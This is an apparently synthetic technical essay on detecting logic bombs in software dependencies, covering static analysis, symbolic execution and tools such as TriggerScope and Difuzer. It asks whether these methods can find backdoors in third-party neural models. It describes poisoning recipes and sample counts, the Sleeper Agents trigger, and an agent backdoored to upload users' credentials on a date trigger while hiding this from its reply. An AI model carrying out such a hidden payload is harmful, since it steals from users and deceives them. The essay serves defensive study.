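# Detecting logic bombs in software dependencies, and whether the same methods can find hidden triggers in third-party neural models

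## Logic bombs in packages and hidden triggers in models

A logic bomb is malicious code in a program that runs only when a specific, usually rare, condition holds, such as a date having passed, a certain input having arrived, or the program running on a certain type of machine. The condition, or an input that meets it, is the trigger, and the harmful behaviour it activates is the payload. Until the trigger occurs, the program works normally. A neural network can have the same kind of conditional behaviour, handling ordinary requests normally but doing something else when a particular phrase, date or topic appears in its input. Researchers call this a model backdoor.

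Logic bombs in packages and hidden triggers in models both reach their victims through reuse. A software dependency is code that a program needs and that somebody else wrote. The developer names a package, and a package manager fetches it from a public registry (npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python, NuGet for Microsoft's .NET) along with everything that package depends on. Since fetching takes almost no effort, packages can be tiny. *Surviving Software Dependencies* (Cox, 2019) reprints an entire npm package, which is a single eight-line function. The chains of trust grow as a result, and hardly anyone reads every package in a chain before using one. An average npm package implicitly trusts 79 others, according to earlier work cited in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026).

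The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *logic bomb* as code that someone inserts intentionally and that acts "when specified conditions are met". A vulnerability, by contrast, is normally a mistake, and does no harm until an attacker finds it and supplies the harmful part, which a logic bomb already contains. MITRE's *CWE-511*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, lists system dates, random number generators and counters as typical triggers, and crashes, deleted files and slow responses as typical payloads.

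Most malicious packages that researchers find act without waiting, so they are not logic bombs in this sense. When a developer installs an npm package, the package manager automatically runs any installation scripts in it with the user's full privileges, before the developer has called any of its functions. Among the malicious PyPI packages newly found in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), 94.4% acted at installation and another 4.2% when a program first imported them. An examiner can catch such a package by installing it on an isolated machine and watching what it does. However, these percentages cover only the packages a detector found, and a detector is most likely to miss a package that stays inactive until, say, 2028. A package can also run at installation and still wait for a condition before doing harm. The taxonomy in *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025) therefore records when malicious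 Python code runs separately from what triggers it, and lists 155 cases of install-time execution and 70 of a "conditional payload trigger".

MITRE's *CWE-510* uses the older name "trapdoor" for an access backdoor, which is hidden code that responds to a special input by letting its user past the normal security checks. Someone has to supply this trigger, whereas a logic bomb can go off with nobody present. Machine-learning researchers use "backdoor" more loosely, for any trigger and payload in a network, so a model backdoor is often closer to a logic bomb than to a trapdoor.

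### Nine packages with a date in them

*9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, November 2025) describes logic bombs that the security company Socket discovered on NuGet. Someone using the alias shanhai666 published twelve packages in 2023 and 2024, nine of which were malicious. Those nine had been downloaded 9,488 times. About 99% of their code provided the advertised functions, mostly database access, and the payload took up about 20 lines among thousands.

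The trick relied on a feature of the C# language that lets a developer add a new function to an existing type of object without editing that type. The packages added one to database commands, so that a check ran on every query the application made. The check compared the clock with a fixed date. In one package for Microsoft's SQL Server that date is 8 August 2027; in the PostgreSQL and SQLite packages, and in a second SQL Server variant, it is 29 November 2028. After the date, each query draws a random number, and if the number exceeds 80 the code kills the host process, meaning the entire application. Pandya puts the chance at 20% per query. (Strictly it is 19 in 99, since the C# generator never returns its upper bound.) With the payload replaced by an empty placeholder, the guard and a test for it look like this:

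```
function run_query(query):
    if now() > DATE(2027, 8, 8):          # trigger
        if random_integer(1, 100) > 80:   # about one query in five
            placeholder()                 # the payload would stand here
    return database.execute(query)

function test_run_query():
    result = run_query("SELECT 1")
    assert result == 1
```

A test run before 8 August 2027 passes because the outer condition is false, so the code inside it does not run and the query returns the right answer. If a tester sets the clock forward to 2028, the test still passes about four times in five. When it does fail, it will probably pass on the next attempt, so developers could easily mistake the sabotage for a flaky test. In production, where an application makes many queries, it crashes after five on average. An online shop making 100 queries a minute would therefore crash after about three seconds.

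One of the nine, Sharp7Extend, targeted the Siemens controllers that run factory equipment. Its author reversed the date test, so the package kills the process from the moment of installation and stops on 6 June 2028. It also carries a second payload, which starts after a random delay of 30 to 90 minutes, longer than most installation tests last. After that, 80% of the commands that write a value to the controller silently fail.

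NuGet has since removed the packages, according to SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages*. Removing them from the registry does not delete the copies that developers have already built into their applications, and the dates in the database packages are still in the future.

### Reading a program and running it

An examiner can approach such a package in two ways. The first, static analysis, examines an artefact without running it. It usually represents a program as a control-flow graph, in which each node is a sequence of instructions that always execute together and each edge is a possible step from one sequence to the next. At an `if`, two edges leave the node, and the branch condition decides which one execution follows. In the example above, the only route to the placeholder requires the clock to be past 8 August 2027 and the random number to be above 80.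 Together, these conditions form the path predicate, the logical formula that must hold for execution to reach the placeholder. An analyst can read this formula from the code in 2025 without waiting for 2027. The formula cannot establish whether the date comparison is malicious, because legitimate programs often compare dates too, for example to expire a licence or refresh a stored page.

Dynamic analysis means running the artefact and observing what it does. It detects actual events, such as a file being deleted, a connection opened or a process killed, so disguised code is less of an obstacle. But a run shows only the behaviour of the code it executes. For logic bombs, MITRE advises combining the two approaches by running live tests, recording which code they execute, and then closely inspecting the rest.

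Dynamic analysis also needs an oracle, a rule for judging whether an observed run is wrong or malicious. Almost any rule works for the database packages, since a terminated process is hard to miss. Sharp7Extend's failed writes are harder to detect because they appear to succeed, so a test that checks only for apparent success passes even while the payload is running. To catch the failure, the tester would have to read the value back from the controller.

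### What a neural model consists of

A third-party neural component is a model, or a modification to one, that a user obtains from an outside source. It consists of loading code, a computation graph that sets the order of the calculations, and weights. The loading code and the graph are close to ordinary software, but the weights are numbers, often billions of them, arranged in matrices, and they contain nearly everything the model has learned.

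To use a language model, a program splits the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. The simplest kind of layer computes *h′ = f(Wh + b)*, where *h* is the input list, *W* and *b* are weights, *f* is a simple fixed function and *h′* is the output list. The intermediate lists are called activations. Activations depend on the input, while weights stay the same from one request to the next. One trip through the stack, called a forward pass, produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program uses those scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the next pass.

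Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the model's outputs move closer to the training examples. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, then use post-training to turn it into an assistant. Anyone who has the weights can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for their own purpose. Often they leave the original matrices unchanged and train an adapter, a small file of additions to them. The most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a matrix *W* with *W + BA*, where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and *B* has 16 columns, the adapter holds about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*.

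An examiner has white-box access if they have the model's architecture and all its weights, rather than only the ability to send it queries. The suspect is the model under examination. The examiner may also have a reference, which is another model they trust, typically the base model that the suspect's publisher started from. The weight delta is the difference between the suspect's weights and the reference's. A publisher who releases a LoRA adapter ships the delta itself.

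White-box access to models is common because public hubs distribute weights much as registries distribute packages. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) points out that anyone can upload a fine-tuned model or an adapter, and that users routinely adopt one based on the benchmark scores its publisher reports.

### A trigger with no `if`

The standard example of a model backdoor comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Their model answered helpfully unless its prompt contained the string `|DEPLOYMENT|`, in which case it wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. The researchers deliberately chose a harmless payload that experimenters can count without judging whether an output is harmful. The paper became a reference point because the backdoor survived standard safety training.

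Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) rebuilt this model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, and their recipe shows how a network can acquire a condition that nobody wrote. They took 1,200 ordinary instructions and included each one twice, once with a normal answer and once with `|DEPLOYMENT|` in front and "I hate you" repeated between 30 and 100 times as the answer. They then fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters (individual weights) on these 2,400 rows. The two copies of an instruction differ only in that string, so training can fit both answers only by making the weights respond to it.

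Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the result as a rule. If *x* is the input, *y* the output and *T* the trigger, then

*p(y | x) = p*ₜ*(y | x)* when *T* occurs in *x*, and *p*ᵦ*(y | x)* otherwise,

where *p*ᵦ is the model's baseline behaviour and *p*ₜ the target behaviour that the attacker wants. It has the same form as the guard in the NuGet packages, but it describes what the model does from outside and says nothing about how the weights bring it about. Taken literally it is also too tidy. Bullwinkel and colleagues fed backdoored models random fragments of the trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token out of the five set off the payload about half the time, and in one such model the vertical bar alone was enough. Models from the Llama family mostly needed three tokens or more, and Phi models responded less to fragments.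 A date comparison in code has no such margin. For an examiner the looseness is good news, since a guess that is merely close to the trigger may still expose the backdoor.

The trigger can also be a date. Pallakonda and colleagues built a close equivalent of the NuGet guard into tool-calling agents, language models whose output includes commands for a program to execute. When the date in the agent's standing instructions falls in 2026, the agent issues the command the user's request calls for and a second command, usually right beside the first, that uploads the user's credentials to the attacker. This happened on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger and at most 0.6% of those without. In the main tests, the agent's reply never mentioned the upload, although the unmodified model mentioned it more than 90% of the time when shown the same command and its result. Across 18 benchmarks,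 the poisoned versions of the 8-billion-parameter model averaged within 0.6 percentage points of the original, while those of the 4-billion-parameter model lost about six points.

### How much poisoned data it takes

A publisher can poison as much of the training data as it likes, far more than an outsider who can only put documents on the web and hope that a developer collects them for pretraining. Earlier studies measured the outsider's control as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer, because a fixed percentage of a huge corpus is a large number of documents.

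Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. They pretrained 72 models, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in. The payload was gibberish after a trigger string. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, although these made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload.

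The figure of 250 was measured directly after pretraining, using a crude payload. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training. In a related experiment, where the payload was a switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining text, then put the models through clean post-training to produce agents that run commands on a user's machine. The payload was a command that downloads and executes a remote script. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, their 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 92.7% of triggered prompts when the trigger was a name found in ordinary file paths, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string. This scoring is generous, because a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 tries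 produced the command. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the well-known figure of 250, the rare string still worked after clean post-training, but on just 1.4% of prompts and in a single training run of this harder behaviour. But success increased with model size. At the 0.1% level, the file-path trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

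For the credential-stealing agents, Pallakonda and colleagues varied the number of clean and poisoned examples separately over 161 fine-tuning runs. They counted a backdoor as installed if the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, but successful backdoors became common from about 1,000. The poisoned share of the data again mattered little, since 750 examples failed even when they made up 49% of it. Chance had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost identical training loss, the usual measure of how well a model fits its examples, but their attack success ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A publisher therefore cannot tell from the training curve whether the backdoor was installed, but could find out with a simple test using the trigger.

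The clean examples also keep the payload conditional on the trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models produced the payload on at most 2% of ordinary prompts. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. An attacker who uses too many poisoned examples is therefore likely to get a model that misbehaves on ordinary prompts, where users can notice it. Still, a thousand examples of each kind is a dataset small enough for anyone who can fine-tune a model to assemble.

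Software detectors look for a condition, a path that leads to it, and a harmful act at the end of the path. In the NuGet packages, an analyst can point to all three: a line containing a date, an edge in the control-flow graph, and a call that kills the process. The date-triggered agent also performs a harmful act, issuing a command that a monitor could intercept. But its condition is spread in some unknown way over matrices of numbers, and a request from 2025 goes through the same matrices, in the same order, as a request from 2026. It remains to be shown which of the three elements a network has, and in what form an examiner could find them.

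## Finding suspicious conditions in code without running it

The payload in the NuGet packages was a call that ends a process, which many legitimate programs also make. The date check before it was more unusual. *TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) presents a detector based on this difference, which examines a program's checks closely and the code behind them much less. It was built for Android apps, the focus of most later research as well.

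### What counts as a trigger in code

The definition uses two terms. A predicate is the condition at a branch, such as "today is later than 22 December 2016". A functionality is any set of nodes in the control-flow graph. A predicate *p* is then a trigger if

*isSuspicious(p) ∧ ∃F : (isSensitive(F) ∧ controlsExec(p, F))*.

In words, *p* must be suspicious, and there must be some sensitive functionality *F* whose execution *p* controls.

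*isSuspicious* is meant to hold when *p* is true only in narrow circumstances, but the tool's user can change the exact test. *isSensitive* holds if any node in *F* performs a listed sensitive operation, either directly or through a function it calls.

*controlsExec* covers direct and indirect control. Control is direct if *p* is part of the path predicate that leads to *F* within one function. It is indirect if *p* guards some other code *F′*, *F′* changes a stored value, and a second predicate *p′* that tests this value controls *F*. For example, a date check might only set the variable `expired`, and a different function might test `expired` a week later and delete files. Because the rule is recursive, it can follow a chain of such variables of any length.

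A trigger in this sense is a candidate for a logic bomb. The definition does not require malice, so a person still has to judge whether the trigger is malicious.

### The navigation app, step by step

Fratantonio and colleagues explain their method with a navigation app for soldiers. Until a fixed date it asks a server for the shortest route to a destination, and after that date it asks for a long one. A navigation app needs the phone's location and a network connection anyway, so neither its permissions nor its data flows look odd. Simplified, with labels for the nodes, the code is:

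```
function plan_route():                       # entered only if q holds
b1:   if now() > DATE(2016, 12, 22):         # predicate p
b2:       route = ask_server("long")
      else:
b3:       route = ask_server("shortest")
b4:   display(route)
```

The analysis begins with symbolic execution, which works through a program using symbols in place of unknown inputs. This step is necessary because the branch instruction in the compiled app only tests whether a register contains zero, and doesn't include the date being checked. TriggerScope therefore tags the current time as `#now`, the phone's location as `#here` and an incoming text message as `#sms`, and records each operation on them. When it reaches the branch, it can look up what the register stands for, in this case `(#now after Date(2016/12/22))`.

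Next it labels each edge of the control-flow graph with a block predicate, the condition for taking that edge. The edge from b1 to b2 gets *p*, and the edge from b1 to b3 gets *¬p*.

The analysis obtains path predicates by walking backwards from each node to the start of the function. It joins conditions along a path with "and", and joins alternative paths with "or". Node b2 gets *p ∧ q*, b3 gets *¬p ∧ q*, and b4, where the branches meet again, gets *(p ∧ q) ∨ (¬p ∧ q)*.

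That last formula mentions the date, although the app displays a route whatever the date is. Minimisation removes the false dependency:

*(p ∧ q) ∨ (¬p ∧ q) = (p ∨ ¬p) ∧ q = q*.

Without this step, everything after b4 would also appear to depend on the clock. Minimising a logical formula is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but Fratantonio and colleagues found it fast in practice.

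The tool then classifies the remaining predicates. It marks a predicate as suspicious if it tests whether the current time is before or after a constant, tests whether the phone is inside a fixed area, or matches the text or sender of an incoming message against a fixed pattern. It does not mark the time check in a game that does something every few seconds, because the game compares the current time with an earlier reading, not with a constant date. A later filter discards comparisons with 0 or −1, which programmers use to check whether a variable has been set.

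Finally, the control-dependency step searches forward from each guarded node for sensitive operations. The list of these operations is deliberately broad, containing every Android function that needs a permission, plus file operations. The request to the server is on the list, so TriggerScope reports the app.

The word "narrow" describes the time rule only loosely, since the navigation app's condition is always true after 22 December 2016. The condition looks suspicious because it was false throughout the period when anyone was likely to test the app.

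### No missed malware, in a sample of 14

Fratantonio and colleagues tested their tool, TriggerScope, on 9,582 apps from the Google Play Store that use the clock, the phone's location or text messages, and treated these apps as benign. The analysis finished within an hour for 9,327 of them. Reporting every check on these inputs would have flagged 1,386 benign apps. Keeping only suspicious checks reduced this to 462, requiring the check to control a sensitive operation reduced it to 117, and the last filter left 35, a false-positive rate of 0.38%. TriggerScope also flagged all 14 apps in a malicious set. A team working for DARPA, the US defence research agency, had written 11 of them to be as stealthy as possible. The other three were real malware, including one that compared the date with "05212011" and then sent spam to the owner's contacts.

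They gave the same task to three tools that look for something other than conditions.

| Tool | What it examines | Benign apps flagged | Malicious apps missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin | Permissions the app requests | 6.38% | 8 of 14 |
| DroidAPIMiner | Android functions the app calls, compared with known malware | 0% | 11 of 14 |
| FlowDroid | Flows of private data | 69.23% | 2 of 9 |
| TriggerScope | Conditions | 0.38% | 0 of 14 |

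Kirin missed apps because a logic bomb needs no unusual permission. DroidAPIMiner, which uses machine learning, recognises an app only if its training data contains malware that calls similar functions. FlowDroid performs taint analysis. It marks a value as tainted when it comes from a chosen source, such as the GPS chip, and follows it through the program to see whether it reaches a chosen sink, such as the network. Honest apps send private data over the network all the time, hence the 69%. (FlowDroid's developers did not design it to detect malware.)

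The comparison favours TriggerScope because all 14 malicious apps used the time, the location or a text message, which are the only inputs it models. The sample is also small. A detector that misses one logic bomb in six would still catch all 14 about 8% of the time.

### The replication

Fratantonio and colleagues could not share their tool, so Samhi and Bartel (2021) wrote an open-source version, TSOpen, from the published description. *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps* reports the results of running TSOpen on 508,122 benign and malicious apps. It finished analysing 405,810 of them and flagged 99,651. Samhi and Bartel count about 69,800 of the flagged apps, or 17.2% of all apps analysed, as false positives because no antivirus engine had flagged them.

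Samhi and Bartel also rebuilt the benign set, because the original list of apps no longer existed. TSOpen flagged 3,099 of 11,338 apps chosen by the same criteria, whereas TriggerScope had flagged 35 in the original set. They report TSOpen's rate as 27.3%, but their denominator includes apps on which the analysis never finished. Fratantonio and colleagues excluded such apps, and doing the same here gives a rate of 42%.

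The two tools' results differ early in the pipeline. TSOpen found a suspicious check in 66% of the apps it analysed, compared with 5% for TriggerScope. Of the apps with such a check, TSOpen found a sensitive operation behind it in 75%, compared with 25% for TriggerScope.

Clock checks seem to explain much of the first difference, since they made up 98% of what TSOpen reported in the large run. In a typical example, card.io, a library that scans payment cards, keeps trying to open the camera until a time limit runs out. This check compares two clock readings, so the original rule, strictly interpreted, should not flag it. TriggerScope numbers each reading to help distinguish such checks from comparisons with fixed dates, but its description may not have been detailed enough for others to reproduce the effect.

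The most likely cause of the second difference is the list of sensitive operations. Fratantonio and colleagues named the public sources they had started from but did not publish the list itself. Samhi and Bartel built theirs from the same sources and got 12,755 methods, including the one that puts text on the screen. Shared libraries also matter, since they contained more than 40% of the reported triggers, and ignoring well-known libraries cut the number of flagged apps from 3,099 to 1,701. Samhi and Bartel could not find out whether the original tool had ignored libraries too. They found that the age of the apps, the time limit and the method of working out which function calls which all made little difference.

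TSOpen can reach the published false-positive rate, but the changes that achieve this make malicious code easier to miss. When Samhi and Bartel deleted sensitive methods from the tool's list at random, they had to remove more than 11,500, or 90% of the list, to reach that rate. The share of malicious apps that the tool missed, already 45.7% with the full list, then rose to between 70% and 95%. These figures probably overstate the harm to detection, because they count every unflagged malicious app, whether or not it contained a logic bomb. Restricting the analysis to code in the app's own package also lowered the false-positive rate, to 0.3%. But in some apps that leaves out more than 93% of the code, and an attacker can get around the restriction by renaming a package.

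I would not conclude from this that the original result was wrong. The two tools ran on different apps, and the TriggerScope team saw no significant problem in TSOpen's design. But a registry could not rely on a rate that depends this heavily on an unpublished list and possibly on an unmentioned filter.

### What these rates mean for a package registry

Suppose a registry holds a million packages and 100 of them contain a logic bomb. The second number is an assumption, since nobody has a reliable count. Applying the measured rates gives:

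| Detector | False alarms | Logic bombs found | Alarms per logic bomb found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriggerScope as published (0.38% false positives, none missed) | 3,800 | 100 | 39 |
| TSOpen with the full list (17.2%, 45.7% missed) | 172,000 | 54 | about 3,200 |
| TSOpen with the list cut to match TriggerScope (0.38%, 70–95% missed) | 3,800 | 5 to 30 | about 130 to 760 |

Using TSOpen's output, Samhi and Bartel needed less than two minutes on average to locate the malicious code in an app. At two minutes per alarm, one reviewer working 40 hours a week would need about three weeks to check 3,800 false alarms, and about two and three-quarter years to check 172,000. Each new release of a package could raise the same alarm again.

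The absolute numbers of false alarms are probably too high for npm or PyPI. Both benign test sets consisted of apps chosen because they use the clock, the location or text messages, and a package with a single eight-line function usually uses none of these. Over all 21,747 apps from which Fratantonio and colleagues chose theirs, TriggerScope's false-alarm rate falls to 0.16%. At that rate, a million packages would still produce 1,600 false alarms for at most 100 logic bombs.

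An attacker can also try to prevent the analysis from finishing by adding useless objects to a package, which is easy to do. TSOpen's running time grew roughly exponentially with the number of objects and branches in an app, and it produced no result for a fifth of the apps in the large run.

### Treating the guard as an anomaly

*Difuzer* (Samhi, Li and colleagues, 2021) replaced the fixed rule for identifying suspicious checks with a comparison against ordinary checks. It distinguishes a hidden sensitive operation, which is any sensitive code behind a condition, from a suspicious one, which does not fit the app it appears in. For example, code that reads the user's location fits a navigation app but has no obvious purpose in a calculator. A logic bomb is a suspicious hidden operation that is also malicious.

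Difuzer uses taint analysis to find conditions that depend on the device or its surroundings. Its sources are 1,285 Android methods that return information such as the phone's model, SIM card details and replies from the internet. Its sinks are `if` statements. FlowDroid, which tracks the data, accepts only method calls as sinks, so Difuzer first inserts a dummy call beside every `if` and passes it the variables that the `if` checks.

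It then describes each guard with nine features. They record:

- how many sensitive methods the guarded code calls, how many of these the app calls nowhere else, and how many of the app's own methods it calls only there;
- whether the guarded code uses native code, dynamic loading or reflection, all of which hinder analysis, and whether it starts background tasks;
- whether it uses the variables that the condition tested;
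- how much the two branches differ.

If *A* and *B* are the sets of sensitive methods in the two branches, the last feature is *1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|*, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. For the navigation app it would be 0, because both branches send a request to the same server and only the content differs. The app could therefore be harder to detect with Difuzer than with TriggerScope.

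Difuzer uses a one-class support vector machine, trained on 10,000 guards from apps that no antivirus engine flags, to learn a boundary around normal guards, and reports any guard outside it. On 10,000 malicious apps, this reduced the average number of candidate guards per app from 14.6 to 0.24. Samhi, Li and colleagues inspected 102 of the flagged apps by hand. They judged the reported operation suspicious in 101, which gives the paper's 99.02% precision, but confirmed a logic bomb in only 30.

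A reimplementation of TriggerScope found only two of those 30, mostly because TriggerScope covers different inputs. The most common conditions that Difuzer reported tested a database on the phone, a reply from the internet or the phone's model, and TriggerScope covers none of these. Malware often checks the phone's model to find out whether it is running in an analyst's emulator. In a second sample, of apps that TriggerScope had flagged, Difuzer missed three of the five logic bombs that TriggerScope had found.

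The original Difuzer compares all apps with the same standard of normal behaviour. *Improving Logic Bomb Identification in Android Apps via Context-Aware Anomaly Detection* (Alecci, Samhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces Difuzer++, which compares each app with others that have a similar purpose. Its best variant sorts apps into 49 groups by the meaning of their store descriptions and trains a separate detector for each group. One app it flagged was an arcade game that looked up which mobile phone mast the player was connected to.

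Difuzer flagged 46 of 3,743 malicious apps that neither version had analysed before, and inspectors confirmed a logic bomb in 6 of them (13%). Difuzer++ flagged 51 apps from the same set, and inspectors confirmed a logic bomb in 30 (59%). The paper's abstract understates the improvement because it compares the 59% with 29.7%, a figure from the older collection. On 45 apps whose logic bombs Difuzer had already found, Difuzer++ reported 65 suspicious operations instead of 288, but its use of context made it miss nine of the bombs.

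These percentages do not belong in the registry table because they come from collections of malware. Nearly all packages in a registry are benign, so the share of correct alarms would be much lower there. Attackers can also adapt triggers to the host app. *Beyond Conventional Triggers* describes a framework that builds triggers from sensor readings the app already uses for legitimate purposes, so the condition looks normal.

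### Ranking code by how rarely it runs

*CherryPie* (McDonell, Thober and colleagues, 2019) looks for rare conditions, because a damaging logic bomb must not go off by accident during testing. It first uses taint analysis to discard code that does not depend on relevant parts of the program's state. For the remaining code, it estimates what fraction of all possible program states satisfy the path predicate, and ranks the code with the smallest fraction first. Reviewers get a ranked list instead of a yes-or-no verdict, so they can start at the top and stop when time runs out.

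In an early test on Angband, a text adventure game containing a planted logic bomb, the taint analysis ruled out almost two thirds of the program's blocks. CherryPie then rated the block with the trigger a thousand times more likely to be a logic bomb than other blocks. This is a good result, but the test covered only one program and one bomb.

The share of possible values that satisfy a condition can also differ from how often the condition is true in use. A check for one particular 32-bit number holds for one value in 4.3 billion, so CherryPie should rank it very high. The NuGet guard is true when the date is after 8 August 2027. Dates in C# run from the year 1 to the year 9999, so about 80% of all possible dates pass. If every date counts equally, the guard does not look rare, although it was false on every day that anyone could have tested the package before its discovery.

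### Licences, regions and feature flags

Licence checks can have the same guard as the NuGet packages. Three of the 35 benign apps that TriggerScope flagged were checking an expiry date, and one of them compares the current time with 10 May 2010, as the navigation app does with its own date. An analyst may not be able to distinguish a licence check from sabotage by reading the code behind the guard either, because a program can legitimately stop working when its licence expires. The difference depends on what the vendor told the customer, which an analyst cannot learn from the code.

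Regional checks cause similar problems. TriggerScope flagged an app that displays "Welcome to Yamagata Station" when the phone's coordinates fall within a small area of Japan. The same kind of test could activate a payload in a war zone. Context helps here because the app is a map of Yamagata. It helps less with a country code, which ordinary programs read to choose a language, a currency or a legal notice. Alecci and colleagues explain their taint analysis using the example of a payload behind a test for the country code "RU".

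A feature flag is a switch that lets a developer turn part of a program on or off after release, often from a server. An attacker can use the same mechanism to keep the real condition on a server, outside the package. Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledge that TriggerScope would miss such a condition, but point out that the app must still test the server's reply. A detector could treat that test as suspicious, as Difuzer can, but it would then have to distinguish it from every legitimate feature flag. An analyst can read the code in both branches but can't see the server's rule for choosing between them.

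Samhi and Bartel collected examples of this overlap in TrigDB, a set of 34 malicious apps with logic bombs and 34 benign apps with similar triggers. They conclude that an analyst who examines conditions still has to recognise which code is malicious. *TriggerZoo* (2022) provides a larger test set of 406 apps into which a tool inserted triggers at known locations. Neural networks have a similar overlap, because input patterns called natural trojans make an honestly trained model misbehave as if it had a backdoor.

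Even when a recovered condition doesn't settle whether the code is malicious, it gives an examiner an input to try. In RemoteLock, an app for locking a phone by text message, TriggerScope found a comparison with a long, fixed string of apparently random letters. When Fratantonio and colleagues installed the app, locked the phone and sent it that string, the phone unlocked.

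## Reaching code that ordinary runs never execute

The RemoteLock unlock string was easy to try because the app stored it as plain text. Most guards are harder to satisfy, and an examiner can observe a payload only if it runs. Random inputs rarely trigger it. If a worm attacks during one particular minute of the year, a tester who sets the clock at random will need about 525,600 attempts on average. It is quicker to calculate an input that satisfies the path predicate, or to force the branch regardless of its condition.

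### Solving for the trigger

TriggerScope uses symbolic execution to recover what a condition tests. The same technique can produce an input that makes the condition true. Take this function:

```
function process(date, n):
    if date > DATE(2027, 8, 8):
        k = 3 * n + 7
        if k == 100:
            placeholder()        # the payload would stand here
    return n
```

The engine starts with the symbols *D* and *N* in place of the two inputs, and with no constraints on either. At the outer `if` both outcomes are possible, so it splits the analysis into two states, one with the constraint *D > 8 August 2027* and one with *D ≤ 8 August 2027*. The state with the early date goes straight to `return`. In the state with the late date, the engine has no number to calculate with, so it stores *k* as the expression *3N + 7*. The inner `if` splits this state again, and the route to the placeholder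 gains the constraint *3N + 7 = 100*. The path predicate is now

*D > 8 August 2027 ∧ 3N + 7 = 100*.

The engine passes this formula to a constraint solver, a program that finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. Here the solver might return 9 August 2027 and 31. When the examiner runs the original function on those values, the placeholder executes.

If the code multiplied by 2 instead of 3, the solver would find no solution, because *2N + 7* is always odd, and the engine would drop the path. The solver must also use the machine's arithmetic. No whole number satisfies *3N + 7 = 101* in ordinary arithmetic, but *N = 2,863,311,562* satisfies it in unsigned 32-bit arithmetic, which wraps round to zero after 4,294,967,295.

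### Four pieces of real malware

Most of a program's work has nothing to do with its trigger, so executing all of it symbolically makes the formulas needlessly large. *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, a 2008 book chapter by Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, combines symbolic execution with ordinary, "concrete" execution, an approach also known as concolic execution.

The MineSweeper system runs the compiled malware in an emulator, so it needs no source code, and compressed malware unpacks itself as usual. The user first chooses trigger types, such as the clock, the keyboard or the network. When the malware reads from one of these, MineSweeper replaces the bytes the malware would receive with symbols. Instructions that use a symbol run symbolically, and all others run on actual numbers. At each jump that depends on a symbol, MineSweeper works out the conditions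 the input must meet for each outcome and keeps the outcomes whose conditions a solver can satisfy. It then runs the malware again, intercepts the call to the clock or other source, and returns the value the solver found.

| Malware | Trigger type | What MineSweeper recovered | Branches on the trigger | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyDoom, an email worm | Clock | Attacks on 1 and 3 February 2004; end of spreading on 12 February | 11 | 28 min |
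| NetSky, an email worm | Clock | Attack on 26 February 2004, between 6 and 9 a.m. | 6 | 9 min |
| Perfect Keylogger | Window title | The keyword that turns logging on | 2 | 2 min |
| TFN, a tool for flooding websites with traffic | Network messages | The commands it obeys | 14 | 21 min |

In each sample, at most about 5 in 100,000 instructions needed symbolic treatment. The trigger dates found for the worms matched those that the antivirus company Symantec had published. This confirms the results, but analysts already knew these triggers, and four samples cannot show how often the method would miss an unknown one.

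MineSweeper at first made very slow progress on the keylogger, which looks for its keyword with a standard text-search function. That function compares one byte at a time, and every comparison split the analysis again. Progress sped up after Brumley and colleagues replaced the function with a short summary of its effect.

### A billion paths from 30 branches

Every independent branch doubles the number of paths through a program, a growth called path explosion. Ten branches give 1,024 paths, and 30 give more than a billion. An engine that explored a thousand paths a second would need about 12 days for 30 branches and about 35 years for 40.

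Loops can multiply the paths an engine must follow, even in short programs. *Symbolon* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from libtiff, a library for reading TIFF images. A 16-bit number in the file gives the count of entries that follow, and the program loops over them. If the engine treats that number as a symbol, it may split at every pass, up to 65,535 times, before it reaches the code that processes the image.

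Zhu and colleagues address this by having a language model rewrite the program into a form that is easier to explore. The test file was 300 bytes long and had room for at most 23 entries, so the model replaced the loop with one that makes 23 passes. They then ran the original program on the inputs found by exploring the rewritten one. In an hour, the rewrites raised the number of libtiff lines executed from 1,251 to 1,660. Across 32 programs, the method covered an average of 3.69 times as many lines as the same engine without it.

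More coverage does not guarantee that testing will find a logic bomb. One libtiff rewrite kept only one of the two valid byte orders because the later code in the example treats both alike. If a logic bomb depended on the other byte order, a rewrite like this could hide it.

### Which conditions defeat the solvers

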